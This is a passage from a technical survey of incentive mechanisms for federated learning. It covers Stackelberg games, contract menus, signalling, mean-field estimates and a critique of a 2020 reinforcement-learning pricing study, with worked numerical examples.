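The server therefore offers higher prices to participants with higher costs. If cₙ doubles while L stays the same, a paid participant's price rises by 59% and its probability of joining falls by 21%. Under the shared reward, high costs can exclude a participant, but here the server needs everyone to join sometimes because the bound becomes infinite if any participant's probability of joining reaches zero.

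Participants who want the model more receive less for helping to train it. The price falls to zero when vₙ = L/3, and above that level the participant pays the server. For example, with cₙ = 4, dₙ = 1 and L = 3:

| Value of a better model to the participant, vₙ | Probability of joining | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | Participant receives 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 0.40 | Participant pays 3.78 |

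The server can charge the third participant because it would join often even without payment. The server then uses this money to help pay others who care less about the model.

The result probably exaggerates how much participants would pay. In the formula, the error bound becomes infinite if a participant never joins, so any participant with a positive vₙ would pay a great deal to join. In practice, a model trained without one participant might be somewhat worse, and that participant might still be able to use it. The server must also know every participant's cost and value. Luo and colleagues tested their prices on 40 small computers and leave incomplete information to future work.

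### Games with three or more levels

In some settings, the participants depend on a supplier. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Stage Stackelberg Game-Based Federated Learning With Wireless Power Transfer*, model a base station that sets a unit payment for training, devices that train the model, and a company that sells the devices wireless power. They solve the game by backward induction and prove that it has a unique equilibrium. They calculate the base station's payment with a trust region method, which repeatedly improves a guess using an approximation only near the current guess.

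A simplified game with one player at each level, and its own easily solved formulas, shows how this works. The base station announces a price p per unit of data, then the charging company announces a price e per unit of energy, and finally the device chooses its contribution x. Training on x units of data takes x² units of energy, and each unit of energy costs the company 1.

1. The device moves last and maximises p·x − e·x². Its best response is x = p/(2e).
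2. The company anticipates this. Its profit is (e − 1)·x², or (e − 1)·p²/(4e²), which is highest at e = 2. It charges twice its cost, whatever the base station pays.
3. The base station now knows that x will be p/4, so buying x units costs it 4x². If it values the data at 10·ln(1 + x), it does best with x = 0.72, which requires a price of 2.90.

If the company sold energy at cost, the base station would buy 1.16 units and its utility would rise from 3.35 to 5.01. The extra level reduces the amount of training because the company adds its own profit margin to the device's costs.

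Formulas this simple are unusual. Each player's problem contains the responses of everyone who moves later, so the first player's problem is often the hardest to solve. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found the base station's payment numerically in *A Stackelberg Game-based Wireless Powered Federated Learning*, an earlier version of the three-stage model. In their simulations, the three parties' utilities were on average 19% to 52% higher than under the comparison methods.

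A game with three kinds of player can have only two levels. Tu and colleagues describe a different wireless charging model in which an edge computer pays the charging stations directly. The devices receive the energy but make no decisions, so the game has two levels. In another model from their survey, a service provider leads two separate groups of followers: the customers who buy the finished service and the data owners who train the model.

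Chu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Two-Level Incentive Mechanisms for Hierarchical Federated Learning*, study a cloud server, several edge servers and many devices. Each device trains a model and sends it to an edge server, which combines the models from its devices several times before the cloud combines the results. The three kinds of player have different choices:

- The cloud sets a reward for each edge server per unit of improvement in its model.
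- An edge server decides how many times to combine its devices' models between two updates from the cloud. Combining them more often keeps the devices' models closer together, but uploads then take up time that the devices could have spent training.
- A device chooses which edge server to join. The edge server pays its devices for improving the model, but more devices also mean more congestion on the wireless network.

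The cloud and the edge servers play a Stackelberg game. An edge server's best response has no explicit formula, so the cloud raises or lowers one reward at a time and keeps any change that increases its utility.

The devices play a different kind of game, in which they form groups and switch between them. After a device switches, the edge servers and the cloud adjust their choices to the new groups. The cloud does not work out in advance how its rewards will affect the groups, so the outcome is not a Stackelberg equilibrium of all three levels.

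Chu and colleagues prove that at least one stable grouping exists if devices consider the interests of their groups as well as their own. They also state that selfish devices settle into stable groups, but the proof assumes that switching ends after a finite number of moves. In simulations with 6 to 18 devices and four edge servers, both kinds of device settled into stable groups. The group-minded devices took slightly longer but reached a higher total utility.

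### What makes the equilibrium unique

A Stackelberg equilibrium is unique if the followers respond to each announcement in only one way and the leader then has only one best choice. The models meet these conditions in different ways.

| Model | Followers' response | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward (Yang and colleagues) | Unique with at least two participants and linear costs | Unique if the value of extra data falls fast enough |
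| Unit price with linear costs | Not unique at the best price | Unique if the server also states a quantity |
| Sarikaya and Ercetin | Unique because energy costs rise with the square of speed | Unique, but with a formula only for identical participants |
| Khan and colleagues | Unique according to the paper, without a printed proof | Depends on an assumed strictly concave utility |
| Feng and colleagues | Unique because each device's data have a separate, concave value | Several leaders; numerical solution without a proof of uniqueness |
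| Luo and colleagues | Unique because costs rise with the square of participation | Unique when the error bound replaces the actual error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unique, with a proof | Unique, with a numerical solution |
| Chu and colleagues | Unique for edge servers if fractional choices are allowed; devices may have several stable groupings | Stepwise search without a proof of uniqueness |

Sarikaya and Ercetin show only that equal prices satisfy the conditions for an optimum when participants are identical, which does not rule out other solutions. However, only one set of speeds can minimise the server's total cost, because the expected length of a round is a convex function of the participants' speeds and the payments needed to obtain those speeds are strictly convex. The same argument works when participants differ.

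The uniqueness of Luo and colleagues' prices follows from the condition on L, which determines each participant's probability of joining. A higher L raises these probabilities and the total payments, so only one value of L uses up the budget exactly. If the budget is large enough, everyone joins as often as possible.

A simple response from the followers does not guarantee a simple problem for the leader. In Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, the server sets a factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of a payment, and each participant chooses how many passes to make through its data. With a quadratic cost cτ² for τ passes, the participant's best response is τ = γω/(2c), where ω measures how close its model is to the shared one. For one participant in round t, the server's utility is then

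γω + γ²·ω/(2c) − t·γ²

This function is concave in γ only if c is greater than ω/(2t), although Javaherian and colleagues state that it is always concave. With ω = 1 and c = 0.25, the condition holds only from the third round. In the first two rounds, the server's utility rises with γ, so the best γ is the upper limit of 1 rather than the value their formula gives.

These proofs rely heavily on quadratic costs. Luo and colleagues choose them "for analytical tractability" and state that their results hold for any exponent above 1. At an exponent of 1, costs are linear, and a participant who gains nothing from the model itself no longer has a unique best response when the price equals its unit cost.

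## Mathematical analysis when costs, resources or other participants' choices are hidden

The solutions so far assume that the server knows every participant's costs and limits. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya point out that, in practice, a server does not explicitly know a participant's computing capability, data quality or data distribution. Participants also lack information about one another and about the server.

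### What may be hidden

Different gaps in knowledge spoil different steps of backward induction, from the participants' best responses to the server's choice of payment.

| What is hidden | Who lacks it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' costs | The server | It cannot predict how much data a payment will attract |
| Participants' resources, such as the amount of data they hold | The server | Its prediction fails when a participant reaches its limit |
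| Participants' choices | One another | Under a shared reward, they cannot calculate their best responses |
| The value of a contribution to the model | The server, and often the participants | It cannot tell whether more data is worth the payment, even if it predicts every response |
| The server's resources, such as bandwidth | The participants | They do not know their own upload costs, so even a stated unit price leaves them unsure whether to join |

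The value of a contribution is particularly hard to know because it can depend on who else takes part. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive a formula for the error of a linear model trained by K participants:

error = (v/K²)·Σ(1/Dₙ) + σ²·(K − 1)/K

Dₙ is the number of examples participant n holds, v reflects random noise in the data, and σ² measures how much the participants' data differ. If v = 100 and σ² = 0.5, two participants with 100 examples each produce an error of 0.75. Adding a third participant with 100 examples lowers the error to 0.67, but adding one with only ten raises it to 1.67. The formula weights each participant's model equally, and the usual weighting by data size would reduce this effect. Still, a participant cannot tell whether its data would help without seeing the others' data.

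### The cost of a wrong guess

The two-participant example can show how much the server loses by not knowing the costs. The figures below are calculated from its formulas, not taken from a published test. The unit costs are 1.5 and 4, the server values X units of data at 10·ln(1 + X), and neither participant reaches a data limit.

| What the server does | Server's utility |
|---|---|
| Shared reward of 4.5 (the best choice) | 1.48 |
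| Shared reward of 3 | 1.35 |
| Shared reward of 6 | 1.38 |
| Shared reward of 2.5, because it believes the costs sum to 7.5 instead of 5.5 | 1.25 |
| Unit price of 1.5 for up to 5.67 units (the best choice) | 10.47 |
| Unit price of 2 for up to 4 units | 8.09 |
| Unit price of 1.4 | 0 |

Under the shared reward, paying a third too much or too little reduces the server's utility by less than a tenth, because utility changes slowly near its peak. A mistake about the value of data has a similar effect. The best payment is 10 − 5.5, where 10 reflects the value of data, so a server that estimates this value at 8 also pays 2.5 and ends up with 1.25.

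Setting a unit price too low does much more harm, because the server then buys nothing. But a server that sets it too high can still do well. At a price of 2, a third above the best price, it keeps more than five times what it would get from the best shared reward. Uncertainty about costs is therefore a reason to raise the unit price, but not by itself a reason to prefer a shared reward.

Participants can also misjudge each other's contributions. Suppose the server pays 4.5 and the lower-cost participant expects the other to supply 0.50 units instead of the actual 0.22. The lower-cost participant then contributes 0.72 units instead of 0.60, and its utility falls by only about 1%. The higher-cost participant can lose more. If it expects the other to supply 1.2 units, it contributes nothing and loses its entire utility of 0.33.

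### What a shared reward reveals

Zhan and colleagues argue that participants keep their contributions private and so cannot calculate their best responses. Yet the payment itself gives them the missing number. Participant n receives τ·xₙ/X, and it knows τ and xₙ, so after one round it can calculate

X = τ·xₙ / (payment received)

In the example, the lower-cost participant supplies 0.595 units and receives 3.27 out of 4.5, so the total is 0.82 units and the other participant supplies 0.22. In a larger group, a participant can infer only the others' combined contribution from its payment, but that is all it needs to calculate its best response.

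This works only if the server divides the reward as promised. It also gives a participant only the previous round's total, and the others may have changed their choices since then. If everyone responds to the last round, they follow the step-by-step adjustment described earlier, which converges in this example but can cycle when participants' costs differ widely. A participant that contributed nothing receives no reward, so it learns nothing about the total.

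The server can also find its best payment after a single round. At the participants' equilibrium, X is proportional to τ, so one payment and the resulting total determine X for every τ. Suppose the server pays 3 and receives 0.545 units. The average payment per unit is 3/0.545 = 5.5, so the server can then set its best payment, 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. It loses only about 0.12 in the trial round and never learns which participant has which cost.

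Besides knowing the value of the data, the shortcut requires that the participants have already reached their equilibrium. If the server pays 4.5 while they are still adjusting, with contributions of 0.45 and 0.10, it will calculate 8.2 per unit and cut the payment to 1.8. Once the participants settle, its utility will be about 1.03 instead of 1.48. The participants also must not distort their contributions to influence the next payment.

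A hidden data limit causes a different failure. Suppose the lower-cost participant has only 0.3 units. At a payment of 4.5, the server receives 0.58 units, calculates 7.75 per unit and cuts the payment to 2.25. The participant then stays just below its limit, so the calculated figure returns to 5.5 and the server raises the payment to 4.5 again. The server's utility alternates between 0.08 and 1.18 for as long as it repeats the calculation. To break the cycle, it would have to detect that the payments and the amounts received no longer fit a single line.

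### Contract menus

The server can offer a menu of contracts and let each participant choose, instead of working out costs from behaviour. *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) used this method to attract devices with high-quality data. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe it as the most common use of contract theory in federated learning with a central server, which they liken to an employer.

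A menu has to satisfy two standard conditions, which Tu and colleagues call individual rationality (nobody loses by taking part) and incentive compatibility (nobody gains by pretending to be a different type).

A small calculation shows how these conditions determine the payments. Suppose the server faces one participant, whose unit cost is 1.5 or 4 with equal probability. The server values data as before and offers a large contract meant for the low-cost type and a small one for the high-cost type.

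1. The small contract must pay at least 4 per unit, or the high-cost type will refuse it. The server pays exactly that.
2. The low-cost type could take the small contract and earn 2.5 on each unit. The large contract must give it at least the same total profit, or it will pretend to have high costs.
3. The server sets the large contract at 5.67 units, the same as if it knew the cost, because this quantity does not make it harder to satisfy the other type.
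4. Each unit in the small contract costs the server 4 if the participant has high costs. If the participant has low costs, the same unit adds 2.5 to the payment in the large contract. The two cases are equally likely, so the server stops when another unit is worth 6.5 to it, at 0.54 units.

| | Large contract | Small contract |
|---|---|---|
| Units of data | 5.67 | 0.54 |
| Payment | 9.85 | 2.15 |
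| Participant's utility | 1.35 | 0 |
| Server's utility | 9.13 | 2.15 |

On average, the server gets 5.64. With known costs it would get 6.82, because it would pay the low-cost type only 8.50 and buy 1.5 units from the high-cost type. More than half of the loss goes to the low-cost type as extra profit. The rest is lost because the server buys too little from the high-cost type. The menu does modestly better than the best single contract, which offers 1.5 per unit in the hope that the cost is low and earns 5.24 on average.

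*Paid with Models* (2024) measures both effects in a setting where participants receive a trained model as their reward. It calls the drop in the jointly trained model's value the information cost, and the participants' gain the information rent. In its experiments, a single contract for everyone was more likely to outperform separate contracts when high-cost participants were more common. When either cost type became dominant, the best design required larger contributions from that type and smaller ones from the other, and the result moved closer to the outcome under complete information.

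Similarly, the server drops the small contract from the menu above if the probability of a low cost is above 71%, even though a high-cost participant will then refuse to take part.

To make that decision, the server must know the probabilities. If nine in ten participants had low costs and the server still used the menu for equal odds, it would get 8.43 on average instead of 9.42. Even so, knowing the probabilities requires less information than knowing each participant's cost. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021) distinguishes two levels of incomplete information in a scheme whose contracts cover data size and communication time. Under weakly incomplete information, the server cannot assign contracts by type and must let participants choose, but it minimises the same cost as before. Under strongly incomplete information, it can minimise only its expected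 cost.

A menu of contracts reveals each participant's type but does not ensure that the participant does the work. In *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2021), types differ in how well participants' data cover the task, and each contract pairs a reward with a registration fee, held as a deposit to discourage shirking. The server tests the accuracy of the models that participants submit, and those who earn no reward lose their fee.

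Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Carpe Diem*, add time to the menu. Earlier research found that poor contributions in the first rounds of training can damage a model permanently, even if later contributions are good. Their contracts therefore specify a joining round as well as an amount of effort and a reward, and pay more for joining early. They derive the menu as follows:

1. The server sorts participants into types by capability, θ, and estimates from market research or surveys how common each type is.
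2. The reward is a salary r plus a bonus θ·h·e, where e is effort and h is larger in the early rounds that matter most.
3. The condition against pretending implies that more capable types join no later than others, work harder and earn more. It is enough to compare each type with the one just below it.
4. The lowest type's utility is set to zero, which determines its salary. Each higher type's salary then follows from the one before.
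5. The server tries the possible combinations of joining rounds and keeps the best one it can afford. With the 25 rounds and ten types of their simulation, there are about 95 trillion combinations before the ordering in step 3 rules out most of them.

The derivation has two weaknesses. A participant's utility in the paper is

θ·h·e − δ·e²/2 − (β − 1)·r

where δ is the cost of effort and β is greater than 1. The salary enters with a minus sign because Nguyen and colleagues assume that the participant's time costs it β times its salary. A higher salary therefore hurts both sides and does not change the effort. A server free to choose would set the lowest type's salary to zero, and that type would keep a profit. The paper's claim that all participants end up with zero when the server knows their types fails for the same reason.

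The other weakness is that, in the condition against pretending, a participant that picks another type's contract still receives a bonus based on its real θ, which the server cannot observe. If the bonus depended on the chosen contract instead, all types would value each contract equally, because θ does not affect the cost of effort. They would then have no reason to sort themselves by type.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their scheme needed up to 47.6% fewer participants and converged up to 300% faster than other incentive schemes on two standard image datasets. They ran these tests on one computer with simulated participants that followed the assumed utilities. The results support concentrating good contributions in the early rounds, but do not show whether real people would choose the contracts meant for them.

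*Carpe Diem* keeps the estimated mix of types fixed throughout training. *Trade Privacy for Utility* (2023) criticises earlier contract schemes for relying on such prior knowledge and uses learning agents instead.

### Signals and prices when both sides lack information

*DaringFed* (Xin, Lu et al., 2025) studies a service in which participants arrive one at a time and the server updates the model after each one. The server does not know the participant's computing power, and the participant does not know how much bandwidth the server will allocate to it. More computing power or bandwidth lowers the cost of training. The participant joins if the reward covers its expected cost.

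The server can influence that expectation by sending a signal about the bandwidth, which economists call Bayesian persuasion. The server commits to a rule that links signals to the true bandwidth, and the participant uses the rule to update its belief. The server cannot make every participant optimistic, because the beliefs it creates must average out to the actual distribution of bandwidth. If it always signaled "high bandwidth", for example, participants would learn nothing from the signal.

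The cost function from the paper's synthetic test can illustrate the effect. The cost is (1 − a)²·(1.2 − b)², where a is computing power and b is bandwidth, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Take a participant with a = 0.5 and a reward of 0.05:

- Without a signal, its expected cost is 0.136, so it never joins.
- If the server reveals the exact bandwidth, it joins when b is at least 0.75, which happens 18% of the time.
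- If the server says only whether b is above 0.62, it joins after every favourable signal, which happens 35% of the time.

In the last case, the participant sometimes joins at a loss but breaks even on average. The server nearly doubles participation without raising the reward. Xin and colleagues simplify this calculation by using the cost at the average bandwidth. Because the cost function is convex, the true average cost is slightly higher, so their method would give a participation estimate of 37%, which is slightly too high.

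The server must also learn how much computing power participants tend to have. It does this through the rewards it offers:

1. It divides the possible rewards and levels of computing power into small steps of size ξ.
2. It begins by trying a reward for each level, chosen so that only participants with at least that much computing power should accept.
3. It records the share who accept and adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for levels it has rarely tried. This is called an upper confidence bound.
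4. For each new arrival, it chooses the reward and signal with the lowest expected payment, and then updates its records.

Xin and colleagues prove that the resulting expected payment exceeds the best possible payment by at most 2ξ. Their test uses ξ = 0.01, so the bound is 0.02, which is substantial compared with the reward of 0.05 in the illustration. The bound does not depend on the number of arrivals, so it does not measure what the server loses while still learning.

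The expected payment is also an incomplete objective, since it would be lowest if nobody joined. Xin and colleagues leave out the model's value because they fix the final accuracy in advance. But the reward affects how many arrivals the server needs to reach that accuracy.

DaringFed still requires that everyone has the same cost function, that both sides know it, and that participants know how bandwidth is distributed. Computing power and bandwidth must vary independently from one arrival to the next, with fixed probabilities, although the paper suggests that the server could relearn after a change. Participants must also trust the server's signal. A server with little bandwidth to offer would gain by sending the favourable signal anyway, so it needs some way to commit to its signalling rule.

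The experiments compare DaringFed only with reduced versions of itself. The table gives the full version's test accuracy after 2,000 arrivals, and how many percentage points lower each reduced version scored:

| Image set | Accuracy of full version | Loss without signals | Loss with a fixed reward | Loss with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.38% | 0.82 | 1.45 | 5.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.11% | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
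| FEMNIST | 64.41% | 7.00 | 4.06 | 21.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.73% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

On three of the four sets, removing either part lowered performance by less than 1.5 percentage points. The large differences come from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Xin and colleagues also report that the server's utility rose by up to 12.6% on synthetic data. None of these comparisons shows whether DaringFed would do better than a contract menu.

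### Estimating the others' choices

*FEDBUD*, in which participants choose an amount of data and a privacy budget for each round, deals with participants who cannot see one another's choices. The server splits a total payment τ according to the logarithm of data times privacy budget. Participant n's utility in one round is

uₙ = τ·ln(xₙ·εₙ)/φ − cₙ·xₙ² − dₙ·εₙ²

where xₙ is its data, εₙ is its privacy budget, cₙ and dₙ are its unit costs, and φ is the sum of everyone's logarithms. The participant does not know φ, so it uses an estimate and treats it as fixed. This is called a mean-field estimate because a single number stands in for all the other players. If we leave aside the limits on total use, the best response is

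xₙ = √(τ/(2φcₙ)) and εₙ = √(τ/(2φdₙ))

To stay within those limits, each participant keeps a running tally of how far it has exceeded its average allowance and adds the tally to its unit cost. A participant that has recently used too much data therefore contributes less in the next round.

The system starts with a guess for φ, calculates the server's payment and everyone's responses, adds up the logarithms to get a new φ, and repeats these steps until φ stops changing.

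*FEDBUD* proves that at least one value of φ reproduces itself, but not that there is only one. Uniqueness within a round follows from the paper's own formulas, however. Substituting them into one another shows that an estimate φ leads to a new value of

A − (N/3)·ln φ

where N is the number of participants and A does not depend on φ. The new value falls as the old one rises, so the two can be equal at only one point. At the choices the paper reports, each repetition should cut the remaining error to about a twentieth.

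Treating φ as fixed means that a participant ignores its own effect on the total. This overstates the extra reward from contributing slightly more data by 1% when there are 100 identical participants, and by a factor of two when there are only two. The method would fail completely in the original shared-reward game, where payments and costs are both proportional to data. A participant that took the total as fixed would see a constant price per unit and would want to contribute either nothing or all its data.

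The server also treats φ as fixed when it chooses τ, so the result only approximates a Stackelberg equilibrium. More importantly, the formula for τ includes every participant's unit costs and running tallies. *FEDBUD* addresses what participants do not know about each other, but the server must still know their costs. Someone must also collect the planned contributions to calculate φ.

In a simulation with 100 participants and CIFAR-10 images, choices became stable after 50 to 60 rounds. The calculated choices gave both the server and the participants better results than constant or random ones. Beating two alternatives is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the experiment verifies a Nash equilibrium. A more useful finding is that reducing the server's total payments by 90% increased the model's remaining error by only 1.3%.

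### Public information and private recommendations

A server can also share what it knows with participants. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI Training under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (Varsos, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) models participants who share a limited supply of renewable energy and choose how much data to train on. They earn more for staying within their share and lose heavily if they draw power from the grid. The server knows the total supply of renewable energy and how much data each participant has available, but only the participants know the quality of their data. The server also sets a penalty for not taking part. The participants then choose simultaneously, so the game among them has no leader.

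Varsos and colleagues compare two ways for the server to share information. In one, the server tells all participants how everyone has been playing. Each participant then simulates 1,000 steps of fictitious play, in which players repeatedly give the best response to how often the others have chosen each action so far. The participant uses the outcome as its plan for the next round. To simulate the others, it must make assumptions about their utilities, which depend on data quality it cannot observe.

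In the other, the server publishes a set of joint plans with a probability for each, draws one at random, and privately recommends to each participant only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if each participant does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs. To check this condition, the server needs the participants' utilities, but it has only partial information about them because it does not know the quality of their data. A participant with unusually good or bad data might therefore do better by ignoring its recommendation.

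The simulations used three participants with four choices each. With a low penalty and similar energy demands, participants who received the public announcement reached the target accuracy of 90% in five rounds, while those who received private recommendations reached only about 77% after ten. The server chose the recommendations to save renewable energy and did not optimize for accuracy, so the gap does not show that private advice is worse in general. When energy demands varied more widely, neither method reached 90% within ten rounds.

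A larger penalty did not always increase participation. In a group of three where one participant needed much more energy than the others, nearly everyone trained when the penalty was 1. When it was 10, the other two often stayed out, and the participant that needed more energy also trained less.

In the main simulations where participants took energy costs into account, they used no grid energy. The settings made this likely because the cost coefficient for grid energy was 1,000 times the one for renewable energy. The simulations calculated accuracy from an assumed formula for the benefit of more and better data, without training a model.

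## The 2020 simulation in which learning agents recovered the calculated equilibrium

Contract menus, signalling rules and mean-field estimates all require prior knowledge, such as how common each cost level is. In their 2020 paper, Zhan and colleagues tried to avoid relying on such knowledge by giving the server and every participant a DRL agent. They tested the agents in the shared-reward game with linear costs, where the results could be compared with the equilibrium calculated from formulas.

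Later work often cites the study, which has 545 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers, according to the publication record of Zhan and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* describes the method as one for "scenarios with incomplete information". How accurate this description is depends on what the agents observe and what information the simulator needs during training.

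Much of the 2020 simulation's design comes from an earlier paper on phone sensing, *Crowdsensing Game with Demand Uncertainties* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's model, a server offers each phone owner a personal price per unit of sensing, and owners keep back some of their phone's resources for their own uncertain needs. Only the server learns. An owner's best response to a personal price does not depend on the other owners, so the simulation calculates it from a formula. With five simulated owners, the server's agent converged to the calculated prices. It earned more than random and greedy pricing, which both paid too much. The 2020 paper keeps the server's side of this design but has the participants learn as well.

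### Two levels of learning

| | Server's agent | Each participant's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | The last five payments and everyone's contributions in those rounds | The other participants' contributions in the last five games, and the current payment |
| Chooses | The total payment, τ | Its contribution, x |
| Receives as reward | The server's utility | The participant's utility |
| Updates its networks | After every 20 payments | After every 20 contributions |

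The participants' learning takes place inside the server's:

1. The server's agent chooses a payment.
2. The participants' agents play the contribution game over and over in a simulator, with the payment held fixed. They adjust their policies as they go and continue until they reach a Nash equilibrium.
3. In the intended system, each participant then trains the shared model on the amount of data it has settled on.
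4. The server's agent receives its utility as a reward, adds the payment and the contributions to its record, and chooses the next payment.

The participants' strategies have to converge before the server's agent receives a result, because otherwise the agent would evaluate payments using the responses of participants that were still learning.

Every agent has an actor network and a critic network, each with two hidden layers of 200 and 50 units. A game with ten participants therefore uses 22 networks. All of them learn with PPO, the method from Schulman and colleagues, which chooses new network weights to increase the average of

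min(r·A, clip(r)·A)

Here A is how much better an action did than the critic predicted, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps r between set limits, such as 0.8 and 1.2.

For example, suppose the critic predicts a utility of 1.35 in the game with unit costs of 1.5 and 4. The server's agent tries a payment of 4 and earns 1.47, so A is 0.12. Making that payment more likely improves the objective until r reaches 1.2. The agent also tries a payment of 7 and earns 1.21, so A is −0.14, and making that payment less likely improves the objective until r falls to 0.8. In practice, A also depends on rewards later in the same batch. After many updates, the agent's payments concentrate around the one that earns the most.

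Running a trained agent is trivial for a modern processor. With two participants, the server's actor takes in 15 numbers and needs about 13,000 multiplications to choose a payment. Training takes much more computation, and Zhan and colleagues warn that methods of this type often need millions or even billions of steps to learn simple tasks.

### Results with two participants

In the main test, with unit costs of 1.5 and 4, the server's payment converged to the Stackelberg equilibrium of 4.5 within the 200 episodes plotted. The contributions converged to the Nash equilibrium of about 0.60 and 0.22 units.

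Zhan and colleagues then raised the first participant's unit cost from 1.5 to 3.5. The server's payment fell from 4.5 to 2.5, and this participant's contribution fell from 0.6 to 0.18. Both changes match the formulas. In the formulas, the other participant also cuts its contribution, from 0.22 to 0.16, because there is less money to compete for, although its own cost is unchanged. The server's utility falls from 1.48 to 0.38.

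The experiment shows that two nested levels of PPO agents can find both parts of this Stackelberg equilibrium by trial and error, without any agent's network receiving the equilibrium formula or another player's cost as an input. Testing the method on a game with a known answer is useful because researchers could then apply it to games that have no formula, where errors would be much harder to notice.

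The simulation is an easy test for the server's agent, however. Once the participants have settled, the server's utility depends only on the current payment, so the best payment is 4.5 regardless of earlier rounds. The agent only has to find the maximum of a smooth curve with a single peak, and it receives the curve's exact value at each payment it tries.

The participants' task is harder because each agent's best choice changes while the others learn. But the test does not include the most difficult cases, since the two costs are always much closer together than in contests where alternating best responses can cycle.

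The paper shows a single learning curve for each quantity and does not report how results varied between repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how often the pricing agents would fail to converge. By contrast, Schulman and colleagues ran each version of their algorithm 21 times, using three random starts on each of seven tasks, and averaged the scores.

It is also unclear how much experience the agents needed, because Zhan and colleagues do not define an episode or say how many games the participants play for each payment. In the algorithm of Zhan, Xia and colleagues, an episode is one batch of pricing decisions. If the same is true here, 200 episodes of 20 payments make 4,000 payments, and even one batch of 20 games per payment would make 80,000 games. A simulator can run these quickly, but if each payment required one real training round lasting an hour, the 4,000 payments would take more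 than five months.

### Results with up to ten participants

In another test, as the number of participants rose from 2 to 10, the server's utility increased from about 3.2 to 7.2 and the participants' average utility fell by 94.8%. The learned results again followed the calculated equilibrium.

Zhan and colleagues report drawing each participant's computing cost and communication cost at random between 0 and 2. Together these give an average unit cost of 2, and the reported figures fit a game in which every participant's unit cost is exactly 2. The last column of the table instead uses costs at evenly spaced percentiles of the distribution the paper describes.

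| | Reported | Formula with every cost at 2 | Formula with spread-out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's utility, 2 participants | About 3.2 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Server's utility, 10 participants | 7.2 | 7.26 | 9.19 |
| Fall in participants' average utility | 94.8% | 94.8% | About 80% |

A particular random draw could differ from the last column, so the comparison does not prove how the simulation was run. But random costs would be very unlikely to reproduce all three figures.

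Identical costs would make this test easier too. All ten participants contribute when costs are equal. When costs are spread out, only the four with the lowest costs contribute, so the other six agents would have to learn to contribute nothing. Equal costs are also the case in which Ghosh and Goldberg prove that best responses converge quickly.

The equal-cost calculation shows why participants lose so much. With two participants, the server pays 6 for 1.5 units of data, or 4 per unit, and each participant supplies 0.75 units at a profit of 2 per unit. With ten, the server pays 7.78 for 3.5 units, or 2.22 per unit. Each participant then supplies 0.35 units at a profit of only 0.22 per unit, and its utility drops from 1.5 to 0.078. Even a small fixed cost, such as the energy for uploading the model, could eliminate this profit.

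Tu and colleagues note that the paper does not discuss how its approach improves the participants' utility. There is no reason to expect an improvement, because the agents reproduce the equilibrium of a payment rule that leaves participants with less as competition grows. An owner who joined a group of ten would get almost nothing for taking part, however well the agents learned.

### The printed settings

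The paper's other results, like its payment of 4.5, fit a total value of 10·ln(1 + X) rather than the 100·ln(1 + X) in its printed settings. With 100·ln(1 + X), raising the first participant's cost would reduce the payment from 94.5 to 92.5. The server's utility with two participants at a cost of 2 would be about 226, not the reported 3.2, and the participants' average utility would fall by 95.9% instead of 94.8%.

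The paper most likely counts the factor of 10 twice. Zhan, Xia and colleagues multiply a logarithm by λ alone. The mistake does not undermine the results, but anyone who copied the printed settings into a new simulation would get payments about 20 times too high.

### What the agents know

Zhan and colleagues designed their method for participants who keep their decisions private, but each participant's agent observes how much every other participant contributed in the last five games. The agent cannot observe the others' costs or current choices.

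A participant with this information does not need a neural network, because it could put the others' latest total into the best-response formula. It could even work out that total from its own share of the reward. The agents do solve a harder problem, since they learn how to respond without using the formula. But the paper claims that participants lack the information the formula requires, which they have in the simulation.

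Later work has kept this arrangement. In *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT* (2025), which covers industrial devices, participants cannot observe the whole state of the game for privacy reasons, but each still bases its decision on the server's past prices and the other participants' past choices.

The offline simulator raises a further difficulty. To train a participant's agent, it has to calculate that participant's utility, which requires its cost. Zhan and colleagues do not say who would run the simulator in a real system, and each option has a drawback:

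- If the server runs it, the server needs everyone's costs. It could then calculate the equilibrium directly.
- If each participant runs its own copy, it needs the other participants' costs, or good guesses about them.
- If the participants run it together, they can keep their costs private, but they must exchange their planned contributions many times for every payment the server tries.

The third option comes closest to the paper's aim, but it would reveal a participant's responses to many different totals, which are enough to work out that participant's cost.

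The server's agent comes closer to learning without prior knowledge, because it never receives the participants' costs and learns only from payments, contributions and its own utility. It observes each participant's contribution separately, which fits federated learning well, since the server normally needs these amounts to average the models. If participants misreported their contributions, the agent's record would also be wrong.

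### A reward without a trained model

The server is also supposed to learn without knowing how much a given amount of data will improve the model. In a real system, it would train the model, test its accuracy and convert the result into a reward. The simulation trains no federated model in the loop and instead calculates the reward as 10·ln(1 + X) − τ. The agent does not see this formula, but it receives an exact reward every time.

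Real measurements would vary from round to round. Near the best payment, raising the payment from 4.5 to 5 lowers the server's utility by only 0.012, whereas a 1% error in the measured value of the data would be about 0.06, five times as much. The agent would then need many repetitions to find the exact equilibrium, although stopping near it would reduce the server's utility only slightly.

The paper's one experiment with real data measures accuracy on MNIST and is used only to support the assumption that the value of data is concave. The game uses a different curve, and the paper does not give the number of images in one unit of data.

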